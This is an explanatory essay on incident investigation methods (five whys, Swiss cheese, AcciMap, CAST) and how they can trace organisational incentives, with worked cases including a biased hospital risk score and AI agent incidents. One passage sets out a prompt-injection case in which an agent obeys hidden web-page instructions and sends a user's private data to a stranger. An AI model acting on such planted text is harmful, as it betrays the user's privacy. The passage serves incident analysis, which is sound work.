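# Post-incident analysis that looks for organisational incentives as well as technical causes

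## What a post-mortem looks for, and where it usually stops

A post-mortem is a structured written review of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what should change. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators and software companies all produce them. When an outside body investigates, the review is called an inquiry. In both cases, investigators have to decide how far back from the failure to look, and many stop at the part that broke or the person who made the last mistake.

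In an invented case, a company that sells payroll software releases an update on the last Friday in March, and on Monday the program pays 4,000 people twice. The error comes from one line of code that sends a payment again when the bank is slow to confirm the first. Nobody caught it because the team skipped the test that imitates a slow bank, which takes nine hours. They skipped the test because the update had to go out before the quarter ended. That deadline mattered so much because the head of product earns a bonus for releases that ship within the quarter, and she needed one more.

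All four answers are true, and each leads to a different repair. If the review stops at the code, an engineer corrects one line. If it stops at the test, the company makes the test compulsory, and if it stops at the date, the next release gets an extra week. Only a reviewer who reaches the bonus will ask whether the company should pay its head of product differently. Until her bonus changes, she has the same reason to cut short the next test or the extra week. The review could also continue past the bonus, since somebody designed it, probably for reasons of their own, and the questions could go on to the investors.

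The fault in the code is the proximate cause, the event or fault closest in time to the failure. The skipped test is a contributing factor, a condition that made the failure more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. The bonus is both a contributing factor and an incentive, which is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the person or body choosing. Money is the obvious incentive, but a promotion, a deadline, a contract, a market position or a regulator's approval can also be one. The engineers may have had no bonus themselves, but they were under production pressure, which is pressure to deliver output, speed or savings that competes with safety work.

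Local rationality is the principle that an investigator should explain a decision by what the decider knew, wanted and was rewarded for at the time. Skipping a test may look reckless after an incident, but perhaps the team knew that the test had passed every time for two years and that the deadline would not move. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older disasters, starts from a similar assumption that people who run a system are generally acting in good faith, on the best judgement their information allows. Blameless reviews in software also rest on this assumption. Local rationality makes the investigator's job harder, even if it can sound like an excuse, because "they were careless" no longer counts as an answer.

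### Five whys, and the trouble with "root cause"

Asking "why?" repeatedly is an established technique. Taiichi Ohno of Toyota called asking it five times the basis of the company's scientific approach, and the "five whys" spread from car factories to hospitals and software teams. Card (2016) argued in *The problem with '5 whys'* that accident investigators should abandon the technique.

Card begins with a story that teachers of the method like to tell, much of which is wrong. In the story, the Washington Monument was deteriorating because of the harsh chemicals used to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders for the midges, and the midges for the lights, which came on earlier there than anywhere else nearby. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. In fact, the building was the Lincoln Memorial, water did the damage, and pigeons had little to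 do with it. Turning the lights on later did cut the midges by about 85 percent, but the chain of whys had left out the tourists who had driven hundreds of miles for a photograph. They complained every day, and the lights went back on.

His second example is closer to a real investigation. A hospital patient receives a drug meant for someone else. One team reasons that nobody checked the wristband, because it was missing, because the printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the manufacturer designed the printer badly. Another team skips the label jam and ends at the hospital's purchasing rules, which treat a printer as "non-clinical" and so not a safety matter. A third notices that two patients with similar names shared a room, and works back through a shortage of nurses and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of "just get the job done". None of the teams is mistaken, but Card's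 full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes, of which a five-whys review would pick out one or perhaps two. Only the third team gets close to production pressure, and it does so because of the first answer it happened to give.

Card's listing of England's National Health Service among the technique's promoters is out of date. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes the technique as a "very superficial review" and unsuitable as a key technique for incidents in complex systems. In software operations, Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014) had already borrowed the criticism from safety researchers.

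The phrase "root cause" draws the same criticism. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object that the name implies a single cause or a small number of causes. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on investigations in community mental health services, finds root cause analysis dominant in over 80 percent of the literature and reports the criticism that the phrase presumes a single cause and a linear path to it. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, use the term "root cause seduction" for the appeal of one simple explanation.

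A procedure can be good even if it is called root cause analysis. The US Department of Veterans Affairs still uses that name, but according to Wong and Pawlicki, its rules require a preceding cause for every human error and forbid investigators to name a violation of procedure as the root. The harm comes from looking for a single root cause, and people who care about incentives are as prone to this as anyone. The bonus was not the only cause of the double payments. Plenty of companies pay such bonuses without paying anyone's wages twice, and the skipped test would have done no harm that weekend if the line of code had been correct.

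Fixing a deeper cause is not always better, either. Card points out that if a perfect safeguard existed, the best place for it would be right next to the accident, such as a device that makes it impossible to give the drug until the nurse has scanned the wristband. Likewise, a release system that blocks each release until the slow-bank test has passed would probably protect the payroll company's customers sooner than a new bonus scheme would. The bonus is still worth examining because it affects every release and whether someone switches the safeguard off.

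### How accident explanation widened

Early explanations of accidents concentrated on the worker. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial injuries, pictured an accident as five falling dominoes: social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Wong and Pawlicki note that the last four chiefly concern the individual. The model has no separate domino for an employer's decisions, such as paying by the piece. Engineers looked instead for the component that failed. Both habits persist, and Wong and Pawlicki report that root cause analyses in healthcare quite often still stop at human error.

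James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, did the most to draw attention to decisions made higher in the organisation. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, separated active failures, the errors and violations of people at the controls, from latent failures, which are decisions by designers, managers or regulators that lie dormant until a local event triggers them. He later called these latent conditions and illustrated them with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each defence (a procedure, an alarm, a second reader) is a slice with holes that open, close and shift. An accident happens when a hazard passes through holes in all the slices at once. Reason (2000) contrasted a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or moral weakness, with a system approach, which examines the conditions they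 work under.

The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations classified 387 root causes from 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984. Reason calculated that at least 92 percent were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8 percent. Most came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. This is decent evidence against stopping at the operator, but it doesn't show whether incentives played a part. The institute's headings for human performance ranged from deficient procedures and training to scheduling, supervision and "policy problems", and none covered what a manager stood to gain.

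Reason does explain in general terms why production tends to beat safety. Money spent on output brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, whereas the results of spending on safety are uncertain and the feedback is intermittent and often deceptive until there is a serious accident. His examples include the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose overworked crew left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open while management pressed them to keep to a tight docking schedule at Dover. Still, he calls the decisions at the top "fallible", which suggests error. Some may have been quite good for the people who made them, but his model does not prompt anyone to check.

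The Swiss cheese model can also lead people to underestimate the chance that every check fails. Suppose three reviewers each miss one fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, one in a thousand gets past all three. If the same deadline rushes all of them, the figure could be much closer to one in ten. Wong and Pawlicki give a clinical example in which a second physicist checks a radiotherapy plan, but the clinic is overloaded, so both physicists are short of time and overlook the same item. An incentive can easily weaken several checks at once.

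The sociologist Charles Perrow had made a gloomier argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly grasp. Perrow argued that if such a system is also tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in, serious accidents will happen sooner or later. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post that contrasts his pessimism with the more hopeful view of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quotes his verdict on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) argued that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist, because no human effort can make them safe.

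Calling an accident "normal" clears the operator, and it tends to excuse the managers too. Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, which rules out incentives by definition. But he also wrote that businesses often have economic incentives not to try very hard. An investigator therefore needs to establish that people were trying before calling an accident normal.

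System-wide models came next. In 1997, Jens Rasmussen described how workers save effort and organisations save money, each acting reasonably from their own position, until their combined choices push the system beyond the limits of safe performance. Of these accounts, his comes closest to making incentives central. Leveson's model treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone lacked the means or the feedback to keep the system within safe limits. Her *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* sorts causes into three levels: what happened, who and how, and why. It lists production pressures at the top level, alongside complacency, poor feedback and badly managed change.

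These models, and the AcciMap and CAST methods that analysts built on them, include a place to record incentives, but investigators may not fill it in. Wong and Pawlicki summarise one such analysis of a radiotherapy error. The analysis details what the therapists believed and why their screens made that belief reasonable, but it lists the equipment manufacturers' beliefs and circumstances as "not described".

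### Culture, resources and incentives

Post-mortems that do examine the organisation often confuse culture, resources and incentives. Culture is what people take for granted. Resources are what they have, which Reason lists as money, equipment, people and time. Incentives are the rewards for what they do. At the payroll company, culture would be the shared belief that the slow-bank test never finds anything, resources would be the single test machine that makes the test take nine hours, and the incentive is the bonus.

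Leveson's account of the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery shows how easily culture, resources and incentives merge. She lists both complacency about serious risks and the low priority of process safety against short-term profits under "cultural problems". Complacency is cultural, but putting short-term profits ahead of safety is at least partly a matter of incentives. She also describes deferred maintenance, which was a resource shortage on the day of the explosion, but somebody had presumably gained by deferring it.

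Sorting the causes matters because they need different remedies. More test machines will not help much if the head of product uses the time saved to bring the release date forward, and a training course on safety values will not change her bonus. In Kroll and colleagues' account, Silicon Valley Bank had the resources: a risk department, a model and an internal stress test, which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues blame both incentives for short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome news, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed. The two reinforce each other, since people come to take for granted whatever has been rewarded for years. But culture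 is the easier finding to publish, because everyone shares responsibility for it and no named person has to give up a bonus. Kroll and colleagues also warn against treating culture as something management can simply install, like an operating system.

### Why AI developers now face these questions

When an AI system does harm, the most obvious explanation is a technical fault, such as a bad answer from the model or a filter that missed it. Kroll and colleagues think much AI safety work stays at this level, improving the model or adding another component around it. They argue that older safety concepts still apply to AI, despite its novelty. Their table of hazards drawn from past disasters lists incentives and "permanent rush cultures" separately. They suggest that in AI firms, the incentive hazard takes the form of internal targets that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews that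 cannot veto a launch. This is plausible, but the table entry names no AI company, and its supporting example is Boeing's 737 MAX. An investigator would still have to show whether a particular AI developer's incentives contributed to a particular failure.

Incident reporting systems do not yet help much with identifying organisational incentives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing frameworks and found no agreed standard for what to monitor or report. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's reporting framework covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as human error and intentional misuse. A developer could complete either report honestly without mentioning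 organisational pressures such as a release date.

Sidhu and colleagues want incident analysis to cover organisational as well as technical factors, and they recognise that this depends on what records a company keeps. Besides logs of what the system did, they ask for records of changed design decisions, documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and who could approve or escalate what. An outsider could at least use these to find out who agreed to skip a test, but the list does not include bonus schemes or release targets.

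## Two methods for tracing a failure through an organisation, worked on a hospital risk score

An investigator with complete records of who approved what still has to work out how one decision led to another, often between people who never met. AcciMap and CAST are two of the most widely used methods for doing this. Both come from engineers who treated safety as a matter of control, and both usually produce a diagram with the equipment at the bottom and the government at the top. Lines on an AcciMap join causes to their effects, while a CAST diagram has separate lines for instructions going to whoever or whatever carries them out and for information coming back.

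### AcciMap and the drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes how his group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory had to keep widening its studies. They began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study the plants' operators, and then the managers who set the operators' working conditions. Finally, they brought in legal experts, because society uses safety regulation to influence managers' incentives.

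An AcciMap has six levels, which Rasmussen illustrates with a truck that left the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. From the bottom, the levels are equipment and surroundings, physical processes and people's actions, company planning, local government planning and budgets, regulators and associations, and national government policy. The boxes on his map include a boulder at the roadside, a driver going too fast, delivery schedules, competition, the road maintenance budget and national transport policy.

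HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, tells analysts to start in the bottom rows with the immediate physical, process and human causes. For each cause, the analyst then looks for the decisions that made it possible and draws lines up to them. At the invented payroll company, the faulty line of code and the slow bank would go at the bottom, the skipped test just above them, and the bonus in the row for company planning. The rows for regulators and government would be empty, which might be correct, but the analyst would have to consider whether any outside body should have required the test.

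To explain how reasonable decisions add up to an accident, Rasmussen pictures work inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safe performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

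Layers of protection make this drift hard to notice. If a system has several defences, a breach of one has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on the shortcuts other people are taking elsewhere. Rasmussen's diagram of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows that, besides the crew being hurried, added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability, and a transfer to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, had changed how the crew docked. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money locally, and none could see how the decisions would combine.

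A broken rule is therefore limited evidence of what caused an accident. According to Rasmussen, workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After almost any accident, an investigator will find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice. Rasmussen also thought that preventing that breach would have achieved little, because some other ordinary variation would very likely have set off the accident later.

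Rasmussen's picture is persuasive, but his evidence is thin. He cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many workplaces faced the same pressure without crossing the boundary. Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station, which makes it an odd example of what he calls an aggressive, competitive environment. Because people often discover the boundary only after crossing it, an analyst with hindsight can describe almost any accident as drift. Dated records that show a practice changing would be much better evidence. For example, a log might show that a team ran a test before every release one year and before half of them the next.

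Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to cope near it. Wider safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them, and he gives anti-lock brakes as one example. It would cost the payroll company very little to display how many recent releases had skipped the slow-bank test. The head of product would then see the boundary, but she would still earn her bonus by crossing it.

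### STAMP and the five steps of CAST

STAMP, the model behind CAST, describes an organisation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (which may be a manager, an operator or software) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. Its actions depend on its process model, which is its representation of the process's current state. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Older methods start from how likely each part is to fail and how bad the result would be.

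Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where the safety equipment worked as its designers intended. Operators were warming a reactor with liquid ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Everyone believed the ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two did react, and produced gas. An automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. The operators had been adding heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays did not show how quickly the temperature was rising.

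A review that looked only for broken parts and mistakes would find few broken parts here and many mistakes by the operators. Leveson also examines the people who left the process control system unable to help during start-up, and the regulators, who mostly checked that Shell had the right documents. But she was working from a published inquiry by the Dutch Safety Board, which gave no reason for leaving the operators without automated help and little information about how the design passed review. Leveson points out that investigators with a control view could have asked the designers. Without the designers' answers, nobody can say whether cost or time influenced them.

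CAST turns the model into a procedure with five steps. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, set out detailed instructions from Leveson's handbook, which come down to this:

1. **Assemble basic information.** The analyst decides where the system begins and ends. They then name the loss (the harm that occurred), the hazard (the state of the system that led to it) and the safety constraint (what the system must do to prevent the hazard). They also list the events without blame or conclusions, along with the questions these raise.
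2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what directs whom, by which actions, and what feedback comes back.
3. **Analyse each component.** Starting at the bottom, the analyst records what each controller contributed to the loss and why the controller thought it was the right thing to do at the time.
4. **Find flaws in the structure as a whole.** These are problems that no single controller accounts for, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
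5. **Create an improvement programme.** The analyst recommends changes to the control structure and, where appropriate, a way to keep checking the hazard.

Incentives belong mainly in the third step, which applies the principle of local rationality to everyone on the diagram. If a manager approved something because her bonus depended on it, the analyst should record that as her reason. But the instructions do not include finding out how anyone earns a bonus. The analyst could also explain the approval by writing that she did not know about the risk, which is easier to establish from documents and less awkward to print.

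The boundary drawn in the first step matters just as much, because investigators won't examine the reasons of anyone left off the diagram. Fowler and colleagues found this when they had ChatGPT 3.5 draft a CAST analysis of a 1990 British Airways accident. Its first control structure covered only maintenance technicians and their procedures. It added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority after the researchers expanded the request, and a later version wrongly placed air traffic control under the flight crew. The model is long out of date, so the experiment is poor evidence of how well current AI systems can help investigators. But human investigators also have to choose a boundary. Fowler and colleagues note that the official investigation of the accident did not extend to central government, while other researchers had pointed to airline privatisation and looser oversight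 in the same period.

### CAST on the hospital risk score

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) works through all five steps on a case from American healthcare. Walsh and Schulker are data scientists at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They took the case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI.

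A health system ran a programme of extra care for patients with complex needs. Places were limited because the programme was expensive, so hospitals used a machine-learning model to help fill them. The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a proxy for medical need. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th went to a doctor for evaluation. A retrospective analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. This suggested that other Black patients had been left out despite being as sick as white patients who had places.

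Cost is a misleading measure of illness because some groups use less medical care than they need. Two patients might have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees her specialists regularly and runs up $20,000 in claims a year. The other lives further from a clinic, misses appointments and runs up $9,000. A model that predicts next year's claims accurately will give the second patient a lower score, though she is just as ill and perhaps in more danger. This can happen even if the model doesn't use race as an input. If Black patients are more often in the second patient's situation, their scores will be lower on average at any given level of illness.

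Walsh and Schulker define the loss as loss of life or injury. The hazard is that the system did not enrol high-risk patients in the programme, and the safety constraint is that it must enrol them. The wording of the constraint matters because it refers to patients at high risk, whereas the model selected patients with high predicted costs. A model could therefore predict costs very accurately and still violate the constraint.

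Their control structure has four controllers above the patients. Machine-learning engineers train the algorithm on historic claims, and administrators approve or reject it. The algorithm enrols some patients itself and refers others to doctors, who decide whether to enrol them. In the third step, Walsh and Schulker examine each controller in turn.

| Controller | Contribution to the loss | Reasons given by Walsh and Schulker |
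|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect proxy for need | They could not see how the model worked, and had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
| Machine-learning engineers | Chose the proxy | Limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure of need available, no feedback on effectiveness in use |
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | It was predicting future claims rather than future needs |
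| Doctors | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | The model made assignments automatically, they trusted it, and they showed a similar bias in their own assignments |

The entry for doctors is the most useful because it suggests that a common safeguard for AI systems, having a person make the final decision, might have changed very little here. The hospital could have reduced the algorithm's considerable authority, perhaps by having it give doctors a score or a recommendation instead of enrolling patients itself. Walsh and Schulker consider several such arrangements in the fourth step and conclude that they would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

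The fourth step also turns up problems between the controllers. None of them were told how the model's decisions were turning out. A simple check of how many chronic conditions the enrolled patients had could have exposed the disparity. Communication was also poor, since the doctors and administrators did not know how the model assigned its scores, and the engineers lacked their medical and social knowledge.

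Four recommendations follow:

- include subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of the algorithm
- train the model to predict something other than claims, such as the number of active chronic conditions
- collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions, so that people can monitor trends between groups
- explore other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the model, such as having the model audit doctors' decisions

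All four are sensible, and a review that examined only the model would probably have produced only the second. Publishing results by group looks like the strongest, because it could reveal a bad proxy even if nobody had suspected one.

### What the buyers were paying for

Walsh and Schulker explain the choice of cost by saying the engineers lacked a better measure of medical need, yet they recommend one, the number of active chronic conditions. The engineers may have been unable to get that information, or able to get it only for some hospitals, although the same control structure shows clinical data reaching the algorithm, and insurance claims normally carry diagnosis codes. If a better measure was available, an investigator should ask why nobody paid for the work of using it.

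The analysis could not easily have answered this, because its diagram leaves out some of the parties involved. It shows the engineers but not their employer, so nobody in it sells the model. It shows administrators who approve the model but do not buy it. It has no insurer, although insurance claims supplied the data. The analysis also treats the limit on places as fixed, although somebody set the programme's budget and presumably hoped to get something for the money.

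Walsh and Schulker do not ask what the buyers wanted or who gained from predicting cost, so any answer is a hypothesis that an investigator would have to test. The buyers may have wanted to save money. A hospital or insurer might pay for extra care in the hope of avoiding expensive admissions later. It could save more on a patient who is likely to cost a great deal than on an equally sick patient who rarely uses hospitals. For that buyer, future cost would be the right thing for the model to predict. The engineers would then have met the specification, and "limited awareness of the social context" would be a poor explanation of why they chose cost.

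The seller might also gain from predicting costs. Claims data already exist in a standard form, and a developer can easily show a customer that a model predicts costs accurately, since the bills arrive within a year. Medical need is harder to define and slower to check. A company that competed on measured accuracy would therefore have a reason to predict costs instead. These incentives could exist even if nobody intended to disadvantage Black patients or knew that the model did so.

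An investigator would look at the sales contract, the product's advertised purpose, the buyer's acceptance test and the business case for the care programme. If these mention savings, cost was probably chosen deliberately as the thing to predict, and whoever wanted the savings will resist a recommendation to predict something else. If they mention only finding the sickest patients, Walsh and Schulker's explanation becomes much more convincing. The documents might also show both aims, such as better care in the brochure and lower spending in the contract.

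An AcciMap would have made these omissions easier to spot. The algorithm and the patients would go in the bottom rows, and the hospital's budget would go in the company planning row. An analyst would then have to consider what belonged above it, such as the rules by which insurers and public programmes pay hospitals. CAST allows for this too, and Leveson's diagrams include regulators and legislatures, but Walsh and Schulker's diagram covers only the hospital.

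### From one case to a hundred

Walsh and Schulker had also looked for patterns in 100 incidents from the same database, all involving harm or a near miss. They found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from mobile systems, often because something failed to keep a minimum distance. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, mostly where software supported decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The common hazards in those cases were imposing a sanction and withholding a benefit, as in the hospital case.

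They observe that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, which supports using methods from older industries. However, the count covers only what was lost and the dangerous state that came before, which corresponds to the lowest of Leveson's three levels of cause. It cannot show how many of the 100 incidents involved production pressure or a badly chosen target. The numbers also depend on which incidents reach a public database, and a pedestrian's injury is much more likely to do so than a patient missing out on a place in a care programme that they never knew about.

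*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for analysing incidents involving AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The framework is partly modelled on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a checklist from aviation that puts Reason's Swiss cheese model into practice. HFACS sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, their preconditions, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An airline's policy of rewarding captains for arriving on time could be classed as an organisational influence, the highest level.

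Ezell and colleagues use three categories. System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, including its training data, its training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, more tool access than the task needs, or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors come closest in time to the incident, but system and contextual factors cause them.

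Their example is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose an agent visits a web page with such instructions and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The developer's failure to filter inputs is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual factor. The cognitive error would presumably be treating text on a web page as an order. Each category suggests a different repair, often by a different person. For example, the developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the page.

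The framework covers the developer's design choices but has no separate level for the developer as an organisation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company said someone had changed the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. Ezell and colleagues accurately cite this as a system prompt problem. An analyst using HFACS would also examine who supervised changes to the prompt, under supervision, and whether the company rewarded speed over review, under organisational influences.

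The evidence that Ezell and colleagues request has a similar limit. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and to give investigators these records and access to the system. Logs that include the agent's written reasoning could explain much about a prompt injection, but would rarely show why a company released the agent before its filter was ready. The framework seems well suited to its purpose of explaining the agent's behaviour, but an investigator who wants to explain the developer's behaviour will also need HFACS, AcciMap or CAST.

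### Whether two analysts would reach the same findings

If two competent analysts produce different diagrams of the same accident, a finding about incentives may depend on which analyst drew the diagram. In a thesis on AcciMap, Branford pointed out that people implicitly assumed the technique was valid and reliable, although nobody had addressed whether its results were correct or repeatable. Researchers have since tested AcciMap and CAST several times, and the results are not very reassuring.

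The choice of method makes some difference. *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, by Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, compares AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by applying them to the drowning of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. The outputs differed significantly, but separate analysts applied the methods, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Salmon and colleagues recommended AcciMap with added lists of standard failure types, in effect borrowing the checklist from HFACS.

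Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, reached a milder conclusion from the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England, which killed one passenger. A set of points had come apart after a local manager forgot an inspection that he had volunteered to combine with another one, at a time when staff and track access were limited. They compared AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian version of the Swiss cheese model, and judged that all three covered the wider system. AcciMap and the Australian model presented their findings more concisely, while STAMP expressed the theory more clearly. The study compared how the methods work and what they produce, but did not measure whether independent analysts would agree.

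In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) measured how far the causes overlapped in four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The STAMP analyses shared 65 percent of their causes and the AcciMap analyses 38 percent. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8 percent. With only two studies per method, one unusual analyst could have changed any of these figures a lot. The 8 percent may also exaggerate the disagreement, since a STAMP analyst might write "missing feedback to the regulator" for what an AcciMap analyst calls "weak inspection".

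The largest of these tests is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty people who worked in safety or related jobs attended two workshops in Queensland, four weeks apart, and analysed a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car. They used AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, with an hour for each. To isolate the effect of the methods, the researchers supplied the contributing factors, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST. Participants placed each AcciMap factor on a level and drew the links between factors. They assigned each CAST factor to a point in a ready-made control structure and classified the type of failure.

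The researchers then compared ten of the more experienced participants with one another, which gave 90 comparisons per method. Their overall measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

Here H is the number of choices that both analysts made, CR the number of options that both rejected, FA the number of choices that only the first analyst made and M the number that only the second made. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between the two sets of choices. The researchers regarded 0.8 as strong. The median score was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap.

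The participants did not agree much better with their own earlier analyses than with each other's, and at least for CAST the level of agreement seems to have been about the same. Comparing each person's first and second attempts gave average scores of 0.49 for AcciMap, 0.47 for CAST and 0.48 for AcciNet.

Analysts using AcciMap disagreed mostly about the links between factors. The median agreement between two analysts was 57 percent for placing factors on levels, but 27 percent for links. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating incentives, because an incentive finding is a claim about a link, such as that a bonus led to a skipped test. Most analysts might agree that the bonus existed and belonged in the row for company planning, but disagree about whether to link it to the skipped test.

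The experiment may have understated how well the methods perform, since most participants were new to them and had only an hour. Analysts in a real investigation have months and can interview people to settle an argument about a link. But the participants' task was also easier in one way, because they did not have to find any contributing factors. The scores therefore don't show whether two investigators would both have discovered a bonus.

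Agreement would not prove the findings correct, either. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared participants' analyses using the same three methods with those of experts, and again found only a weak to moderate match. The experts could be wrong, but real accidents have no definitive analysis to use for comparison instead.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* also describes a healthcare study in which three teams independently drew AcciMaps, with 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams were more consistent about people and physical processes than about organisational factors, which is where incentives usually appear. This may be partly because it is easier to establish that a printer was broken than what a manager's motives were. Investigators can reduce the problem by having two people draw the diagram separately and by recording,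 beside every line, the document or interview that supports it. At the payroll company, if the head of product had emailed the team asking them to skip the test so that the release would count towards her bonus, that email would support the line between the bonus and the skipped test far better than a third analyst's judgement.

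## How to show that an incentive made a failure predictable

If the payroll company's investigators find that email, they can show that the head of product asked the team to skip the test, and why. But they can't show that anyone could have foreseen trouble, or that a different bonus would have prevented it. To show either, they need a theory of how rewards change behaviour, and evidence that the theory fits the case.

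### Paying for measurable work

Economists have a standard theory of how rewarding measured work can lead people to neglect other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer (the "principal") who wants a worker (the "agent") to do several things but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creativity. The teachers then have a reason to concentrate on the tested skills and neglect the rest.

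In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. Each measurable task produces a signal equal to the agent's effort plus random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus each signal multiplied by a rate, and the agent works harder at a task until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra effort. The employer looks for the rates that produce the most value after allowing for the agent's effort and for a cautious person's dislike of an income that depends partly on luck.

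At the payroll company, let task 1 be getting releases out, which is easy to measure, and task 2 be careful testing, which the company does not measure at all. The best rate of pay for releases is then:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of a little more effort on releases and on testing, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the amount of random error in the measure of releases.

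The numerator matters most for safety. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of testing the agent gives up for each extra unit of effort on releases. Suppose an hour on releases is worth $100 to the company, an hour of testing is worth $150, and each extra hour on releases takes half an hour from testing. The company then gains only $25 from the extra hour. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the denominator equals 1 and the best rate is $25 an hour. A company that ignored testing would pay $100 an hour for work that brings in $25. If an hour of testing were worth $200, the best rate would be zero.

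This result depends on C₁₂ being positive, which means that the two tasks compete for the agent's time or attention. If C₁₂ is negative, as it might be if the team's automated tests also made each release quicker to build, the minus sign in the top line becomes a plus and the company should reward releases more strongly. An investigator therefore has to establish that the safety work competed with the rewarded work. Even if safe products sell better, the two may still compete, because a company may do best with both speed and safety while the person doing the work has to choose between them.

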